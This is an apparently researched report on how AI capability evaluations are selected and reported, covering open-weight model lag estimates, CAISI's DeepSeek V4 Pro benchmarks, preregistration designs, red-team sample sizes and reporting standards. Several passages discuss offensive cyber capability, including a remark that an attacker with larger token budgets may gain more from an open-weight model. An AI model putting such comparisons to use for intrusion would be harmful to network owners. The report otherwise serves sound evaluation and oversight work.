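Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind leading models depend on the tests used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores on general tests. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch AI's cyber index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on short cyber tasks and on a simulated company network. Lyptus Research measured the length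 of cyber tasks that models can complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Kind of test | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
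| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | almost 7 months |

Barry's estimate of the lag on cyber is about twice Raschka's estimate of the lag on general tests, but Barry measured Z.ai's GLM‑5.3 and Raschka measured Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in different months. A new release can change the lag overnight. The two estimates based on Epoch AI's indices use more similar methods and differ less, though one is an average over the year and the other describes a single model. Counting only American open-weight models would almost double the reported lag, since Raschka put the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

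AISI's two estimates are for the same model, Z.ai's GLM‑5.2, so they isolate the effect of the tasks better. On short tasks, GLM‑5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in cyber even when it was new.

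Open-weight models may have more trouble carrying out a long plan than solving separate problems. But AISI considers the longer lag on simulated networks weaker evidence, because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the plan.

AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones, and only eight of the 70 were at expert level. AISI then repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before, so the four-month estimate does not depend on the subset.

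In other tests, the token limit matters more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. Lyptus Research found that with two million tokens, GPT‑5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take people 3.1 hours. With ten million, it could complete tasks that take people 10.5 hours. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the group's estimated pace of one doubling every 5.7 months. The open-weight lag is 5.7 months, so an attacker who can afford five times as many tokens may get more from an open-weight model than from a newer closed one at the lower limit.

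The best open-weight models are behind in all these estimates, so the choice of tests affects only the size of the lag. That size matters to a defender deciding whether to finish urgent repairs within three months or seven. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other skills. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 52% on the text-only VCT in the Beam report's comparison, more than twice the experts' 21.1%.

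### DeepSeek V4 Pro on the US government's tests

The clearest disagreement between a developer's tests and an outside evaluator's concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT‑5, which was about eight months old.

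CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not have picked those that made DeepSeek look bad. It used nine benchmarks in five fields for the detailed comparison. Two were held out from developers: PortBench, in which models translate programs into other programming languages, and a private part of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2.

| Benchmark | Held out | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
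| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | No | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 96% | 94% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | No | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Yes | 46% | 63% |

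DeepSeek averages 87.8% on the first six benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. On the last three, DeepSeek averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. A reader who saw only the first six results would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up, but the last three reverse that conclusion. This is the strongest reversal among the biology and cyber cases, though no company's capability threshold depended on it.

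The gap on held-out tests could mean that DeepSeek's model had seen questions from the public tests or that its developers had tuned it to them. But CAISI built its cyber benchmark from challenges on a public website, and the gap on it is almost as large, at 14 points. All three benchmarks with large gaps are also much harder for these models than most of the others, and both models already scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, so difficulty and the type of task could explain much of the difference.

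CAISI's weighting also affects the size of the gap. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the single cyber test. Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 points in a plain average of all nine scores, and by 7.7 when each field has equal weight. CAISI's actual estimate came from a one-parameter item response model, which put Opus 4.6 ahead by 199 points on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Equal weighting is defensible, but DeepSeek could reasonably have preferred the plain average, which would have made its model look closer to Opus 4.6 without leaving out any tests.

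## Preregistration and other limits on choice

CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. But an evaluator who commits only to a list of benchmarks can still decide later which tasks to drop, how to weight the scores and how large a gap matters. A useful preregistration records all such decisions before anyone sees the results, with a date that other people can check.

### What a registration has to fix

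| Choice | What to record | What a researcher could otherwise do after seeing results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population of tasks | The kind of task, its sources and its range of difficulty | Present a coding test as a test of reasoning |
| Split | The exact items, or the random procedure that will pick them | Report whichever part has the better score |
| Exclusions | Which faults justify removing an item, who judges them, and how to score an item that fails to run | Look for faults only among the items the model failed |
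| Discrimination | The cut-off, the models used to estimate it, and what happens to items that every model failed | Move the cut-off until the gain looks large or small |
| Comparison models | Names, versions and settings | Compare the model with a weaker rival |
| Decision rule | The result that leads to each verdict | Decide that a score near the threshold is below it |
| Deviations | Who can change the plan, until when, and how to report the change | Present a changed plan as the original |

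The researcher also has to fix the scaffold, the token limit and the number of attempts in advance, because these can change a score as much as the test items do. A registration should list every benchmark the researcher intends to run. Without this list, readers can't adjust the best result for the number of comparisons made.

Registering before seeing results is hard for an AI company because its staff test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so they may know roughly how the final version will score. They should therefore state which versions they have already tested, and on which items.

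### A sample registration

Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, wants to know whether its new model, Wren 4, could break into company networks without an expert's help. Its safety policy sets the level of concern at a 20% success rate. Larkfield and an outside auditor could register this plan:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Rule-out test for unaided network intrusion |
| Population of tasks | Simulated break-ins that take a professional 2 to 20 hours, written by two outside contractors |
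| Split | The auditor draws 200 tasks at random from a private pool of 600. Larkfield tunes its scaffold on 100 separate tasks. |
| Exclusions | The auditor removes faulty tasks before the draw. A task that fails to run twice counts as solved. |
| Discrimination | A reviewer checks tasks with an estimated discrimination below 0.3 among 80 older models, and removes them only if they are faulty. Tasks that every older model failed stay in. |
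| Comparison models | Wren 3 and the best open-weight model available on 1 April, with the same settings. Their scores do not affect the verdict. |
| Settings | Safeguards off, one attempt per task, 10 million tokens, scaffold frozen on 1 April |
| Decision rule | Larkfield rules out the capability if Wren 4 solves 30 tasks or fewer. Otherwise it applies stronger safeguards. |
| Deviations | Larkfield publishes each change with its date and reason, and the verdict under both versions. After the first result, no change can turn "not ruled out" into "ruled out". |
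| Replacement | If Wren 4 solves more than 160 tasks, the auditor builds a harder test. The safeguards stay on in the meantime. |

The limit of 30 follows from the 20% level of concern. A model that would solve 20% of such tasks in the long run has a 4.3% chance of solving 30 or fewer out of 200, so the test would rarely clear it by mistake. The test would clear a model with a true rate of 10% about 99% of the time, but one with a true rate of 15% only about 55% of the time. Larkfield accepts these false alarms to reduce the chance of clearing a model that has reached the level of concern. If Larkfield could test Wren 4 on five separate sets of 200 tasks and publish only the lowest score, the chance of clearing it if its true rate were 20% would rise from 4.3% to about 20% (1 − 0.957⁵).

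The rule for broken tasks can decide the verdict. Suppose Wren 4 solves 27 tasks and six others fail to run. Counting the six as solved gives 33 out of 200, so Larkfield has to apply the safeguards. Dropping them gives 27 out of 194, which clears the model. Researchers can defend either rule, and OpenAI and Epoch AI both drop SWE-bench Verified tasks that don't run properly. But Larkfield has to choose a rule before it knows what verdict each one would produce.

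The plan can still be bad. If the contractors write tasks that are harder than real break-ins, a dangerous model could fail most of them, and Larkfield would reach the wrong verdict even though it followed its own rules.

### A two-stage template

In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) designed a preregistration form for researchers who build predictive models, and gave an example of how much the framing of a problem can matter. A model can predict with almost 100% accuracy whether a social media post will be shared at least ten times, because very few posts are. When researchers used the same data to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

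Researchers fill in the form in two stages:

- **Before training**, they record the question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filters, the measures of success and the models they will compare against. They may already have looked at each variable, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome.
- **Before testing**, they describe the finished model, including its random seeds and computing budget. They also state whether they have ever accessed the test data and what they have changed since the first stage.

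Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible inputs. They chose different outcomes, and several needed reminders to commit to a single plan. One later preferred another way of filling in missing answers but kept the one they had registered.

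Five of the six interviewees saw benefits in the preregistration form. But when the interviewers asked what they would do if the test score was disappointing, three described steps that would reuse the test data. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating their registration.

The trial had six students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form reduces bias. It suggests that a form alone is not enough, since half the students would have broken its central rule just after using it. An outsider who holds the test data and releases it once would give stronger protection.

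Hofman and colleagues expected standard benchmarks to leave researchers less freedom than open-ended questions do. That is true within one benchmark, but their preregistration form has no entry for the other benchmarks a developer ran. Much of the freedom in AI announcements comes from choosing which benchmarks to report.

### PREP-Eval

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a fuller procedure for testing any kind of AI system. It has six phases:

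1. State the purpose of the evaluation, then the technical objectives and what would count as success.
2. Compare the available tests, choose among them, justify the choice and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register everything so far in a time-stamped archive.
4. Run pilots, collect the data and check its quality.
5. Carry out the planned analysis, and examine any unexpected patterns.
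6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan and file the final report next to the original registration.

Carro and colleagues separate the purpose from the technical objectives because many evaluators start by asking what they can measure. They looked at recent reports from leading AI developers, who mostly justified their benchmarks by popularity and didn't disclose whether they had run others and left them out. Under PREP-Eval, a company would have to explain its choice of benchmarks before it had any scores.

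An evaluator can make the registration public or show it only to a reviewer or regulator. Carro and colleagues recommend getting feedback when registering, partly to stop people from registering a study they have already finished. Someone who already has the results can't easily comply if a reviewer demands changes to the plan.

Evaluators can still return to an earlier phase and change the plan if they explain why. PREP-Eval therefore does more to disclose evaluators' choices than to limit them. Carro and colleagues illustrated the procedure with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so nobody has yet shown that it changes what evaluators report.

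Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for purely exploratory work, routine tests with settled methods, and evaluations on very short timelines. The last exception is a problem because companies often test for dangerous capabilities in a hurry just before a release. A company could reduce the problem by writing most of the plan once and reusing it for each model, and Carro and colleagues count reusable materials among PREP-Eval's benefits.

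### What a clean result can rule out

*Red-teaming* means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calls on evaluators to register four things before anyone decides whether to release the model: the categories of harm, the rate of harm they want to be able to detect, how they will choose prompts and what result will decide the matter.

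The detectable rate matters because models with very different rates of harmful answers can all produce none in a test. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True rate of harmful answers | No harm in 520 prompts | No harm in 2,100 prompts | No harm in 10,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
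| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to them, that is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result more often than not. A company that registers 1 in 1,000 as its target would know before testing that it needs about 3,000 prompts for a model with that rate to have less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses.

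Kaur also derives the decision criterion from how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and thinks before testing that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify release, a clean result must be at least 100 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 prompts. At a tenth of those rates, it takes about 9,200. If the regulator registers in advance how much worse one mistake is than the other, they can't lower the standard later to suit a test that turned out to be too small.

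Evaluators should also register the unit they will count, such as prompts or answers. In its report on Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic flagged four of 328 prompts after collecting five answers to each. Kaur points out that readers can't work out from this what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which matters because users receive answers.

Kaur assumed the harm rates in these calculations. Real prompts are often variations on a few templates, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Skilled testers who adapt to the model's answers may provide much more evidence, but Kaur would count their whole campaign as one trial because each attempt builds on the last.

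### Registering before the model exists

Researchers can try many settings on a public model before they preregister the one that gives the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that they register their method first and then apply it to the next suitable model that a company releases. The proposal is meant for researchers who use models as measuring tools, for example to classify texts, but evaluators could use the same idea for capability tests.

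Thomas and colleagues asked models to compare 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judge which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so a report of a clear fall in calories would be wrong. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The false effect disappeared with the next model in 32 of 44 cases. In another task, where models looked for AI-written text in old peer reviews, it disappeared in 17 of 23 cases. In an experiment the researchers registered in March 2026, six of seven false effects disappeared with the next model.

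Luck could explain much of the result for the diaries. A model choosing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so 69% of false effects would disappear on a new try even if nobody had tuned anything, compared with the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. The method is useful because it protects against both lucky and tuned results. It also adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

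An outside evaluator could register a set of benchmarks today and use it on whichever model a company releases next. The company would have to register before training to get the same protection.

### A registered audit of fixed answers

For *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) saved each model's answers and rescored the same answers to see how the rankings changed. They changed one scoring choice at a time, such as the official answer key, the scoring formula or how confident a model had to be for an answer to count. They registered their analysis on 3 October 2026 and published the results in November.

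The main task was relation extraction, in which a program reads a document and lists facts that connect the names in it, such as a person's place of birth. The researchers used 498 documents and measured how much better each program did on facts stated within one sentence than on facts spread over several.

With the original answer key, this gap was 3.1 points larger for one program than for another. With a revised key that added missing facts, it was 0.5 points smaller. The second difference is within the noise, so a clear difference had become a tie. Lu and colleagues checked 57 such changes and found 13 reversals:

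| Scoring choice that changed | Reversals |
| --- | --- |
| Required confidence | 10 |
| Answer key | 3 |
| Scoring formula | 0 |

In 11 of the 13, the shift was too large to be noise, and ten of those remained so after correction for the number of checks. But the ten reversals in the first row all come from one comparison, between using a single confidence level for every program and setting a level for each, so they are far from ten independent findings.

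Lu and colleagues also re-scored three published rankings, using retrained copies of the programs. One ranking reversed with the revised key. A second held, but the margin shrank by almost two thirds. The third had already failed to reproduce on these documents with the original key. On another relation-extraction benchmark, a corrected key reversed the order of 88 of the 990 pairs among 45 systems. In a test of three coding models, stricter grading lowered scores by 7 and 14 points on two benchmarks without changing the models' order.

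The registration supports some of these results better than others. Lu and colleagues registered three main comparisons. Two held up, and the third depended too much on individual training runs. The search for reversals was exploratory, and some of the data existed before the registration. Lu and colleagues kept their failed predictions. For instance, they expected one effect to point the same way in fewer than 12 of 15 runs, but it did so in 13.

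The auditors also logged 147 amendments to their plan in less than two months. Readers can trace every change, which is more than most studies allow, but a plan that changes so often does little to limit the auditors' choices. The audit also covers mostly specialised language models, so it can't show how often the leading general models would change rank. It is good evidence that a new answer key can reverse a close ranking, so evaluators who correct a benchmark should re-score the old answers too.

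### Reporting every reasonable result

In a *robustness analysis*, researchers repeat the analysis under every reasonable choice and report the range of results. Vaccaro's study of 2,430 combinations of prompts and models was one example.

CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. There are 511 ways to select one or more of them. By simple average, Opus 4.6 leads in 465 of these selections, DeepSeek leads in 42 and the two tie in four. A company could easily find a selection that puts DeepSeek ahead, though few selections do.

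Many of the 511 selections are also unreasonable, since some contain a single mathematics test. Only 63 include at least one benchmark from each of CAISI's five fields. With the fields weighted equally, Opus 4.6 leads in all 63, by 5.8 to 9.4 points. The result therefore depends on which selections count as reasonable, so researchers should register that rule as well. Even then, the analysis covers only benchmarks that somebody ran.

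Lu and colleagues tested a version that produces a single ranking. They averaged each system's results over several scoring methods and treated two systems as tied when the difference between them was within the noise. For German–English translation, this ranking correlated with human judgements at 0.70, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for the individual methods. For Chinese–English, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.73 to 0.77.

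The declared ties included all 14 pairs whose order depended on the scoring method. But 66% of the ties in the first language pair and 88% in the second were false, and the individual methods had similar problems. In relation extraction, the ties included only three of the 13 reversals. Averaging is therefore useful mainly when nobody knows which scoring method is best, and it often leaves close comparisons undecided.

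When alternative analyses give a range of results, a company needs a rule for deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's three breakpoints gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, on both sides of the threshold of 2. A company that acts on the most alarming result will have more false alarms as it adds alternatives, while one that acts on the least alarming result can keep adding alternatives until one falls below the threshold.

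### Hidden tests and reporting standards

Kaur also wants independent bodies to maintain hidden tests. These pass the choice of items from the developer to the evaluator.

Reporting standards let developers choose their tests but require them to give more detail about them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should explain which results would rule a capability in or out, how many items the test has, how they graded it, which model version and safeguards they used, and how people perform on it. They should also report what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they preregistered those criteria.

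This would have helped readers of Anthropic's bioweapons-planning test, whose scale the company had not explained. But the standard covers only the quality of the report, so a company could meet it with a test that is far too hard. Its checklist also has no question about tests that a developer ran but did not report.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one database, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

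The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website shows side by side which details were disclosed and which were not. This makes omissions easier to notice, but the database can't include scores that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration systems to handle commitments made before a test.

NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers automated benchmark tests. NIST compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration, according to *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a Manifund funding page for a project on verifiable commitments. Such guidance encourages evaluators to commit early but can't by itself prove that they did.

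| Method | Freedom it removes | Freedom it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preregistration | Changing tests, exclusions or the decision rule after seeing results | Choosing a favourable test in advance, or running others without registering them |
| Robustness analysis | Reporting only the most convenient of several results | Deciding which alternatives are reasonable |
| Hidden tests by an independent body | The developer's choice of items, and tuning to them | The evaluator's choices, and the developer's choice of model version and publicity |
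| Reporting standards | Concealing how a reported test worked | Choosing the test, and leaving out others |

An evaluator can combine these methods, as CAISI did by including held-out tests in its advance selection.

### When a test has to change

The most serious practical objection to preregistration is that AI tests go out of date quickly. A company that had registered SWE-bench Pro as a rule-out test, for example, would have had to replace it within about eight months.

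In March 2024, METR set out an example protocol for testing whether AI systems could do serious harm on their own. It recommended cautious thresholds, and thought that a company whose model reached one should often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. But it warned that developers would be under pressure to "construct the new evals to produce the desired result". They would already know which verdict they wanted, and they could try out the new tasks on the model. METR proposed that independent experts, and where possible the public, scrutinise the new tests, but it did not specify a procedure.

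Anthropic was in a similar position afterwards, when it replaced its AI-research tasks with the slope ratio and later tightened its threshold. When the same company builds the new test, writes the rule and sees the results first, outsiders cannot rule out that it was aiming for a particular verdict, though these changes do not show that Anthropic was.

The scoring method in METR's protocol makes some updates to the task set safer. METR sorted tasks into levels by how long they take people, with tasks in each level taking four times as long as those in the level before. A model's score *L* is the sum of its average success rates on the levels, and its time horizon is 4ᴸ minutes. If a model solves 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks on the first five levels and none above, *L* is 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours. Adding 50 easy tasks to the first level would raise the share of all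 tasks solved but leave the score at 3.34.

This works only if the new tasks at a given level are about as hard for AI as the old ones. When METR changed the tasks in its later time-horizon test, GPT‑5's horizon rose by 55%, even though that test also rates tasks by how long they take people.

A company can therefore register how it will replace a test, as in the Larkfield example. It can specify the score that triggers a replacement, assign the replacement to people who have no access to the new model, and run both tests on the same older models to compare scores. The old verdict should stand until the new test is ready.

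### Other objections

**Developers can train against a published plan.** An evaluator can prevent most such training by publishing the kind of task, the sampling method and the decision rule while keeping the test items secret. To prove later that nobody swapped the items, the evaluator can publish a *hash* of the file that contains them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file changes the code. Lu and colleagues did this with their registration. But a company could publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suits it, so the archive also has to show how many plans each company filed.

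Testers often discover a dangerous ability by trying things that nobody planned. Carro and colleagues and Hofman and colleagues both argue that preregistration allows such exploration as long as researchers label it. A surprising finding can then become the subject of a new registered test. This argument is sound, but the new test needs fresh items, which are expensive for difficult tasks. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) also cites a survey in which researchers associated preregistration with longer projects and more stress, though on the whole they still recommended it.

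Nobody should publish detailed questions about making biological weapons, but keeping them secret prevents readers from checking the test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. Carro and colleagues also allow private registrations. Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement if the reviewer is free to disagree in public. The redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed show the limits of this arrangement.

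### Who has adopted preregistration

Among the bodies that test leading models, government institutes have gone furthest toward preregistration. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it used preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. CAISI partly did the same when it chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance.

Some researchers have registered studies of AI capability or of how people report it, as Hong and colleagues did for their laboratory trial. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability, has a registered protocol with rules for including papers, defining the leading models and handling missing values. It also lists departures from the plan. The protocol's time stamp predates the paper's publication, but that alone does not prove that it predates the results.

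Several organisations recommend preregistration or something close to it. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) describes preregistration as a gold standard. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, puts defining objectives and selecting tests before designing the protocol. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government asks evaluators to explain why they chose their measures and methods. Two of PREP-Eval's creators work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

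Academic publishing has changed less. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, AI research venues did not require preregistration in 2025.

Anthropic limited some of its later choices by publishing a threshold for AI-accelerated research, a factor of 2, before it had to apply the threshold to Mythos Preview. However, it had not fixed the benchmarks, models or breakpoint that would determine the measured ratio.
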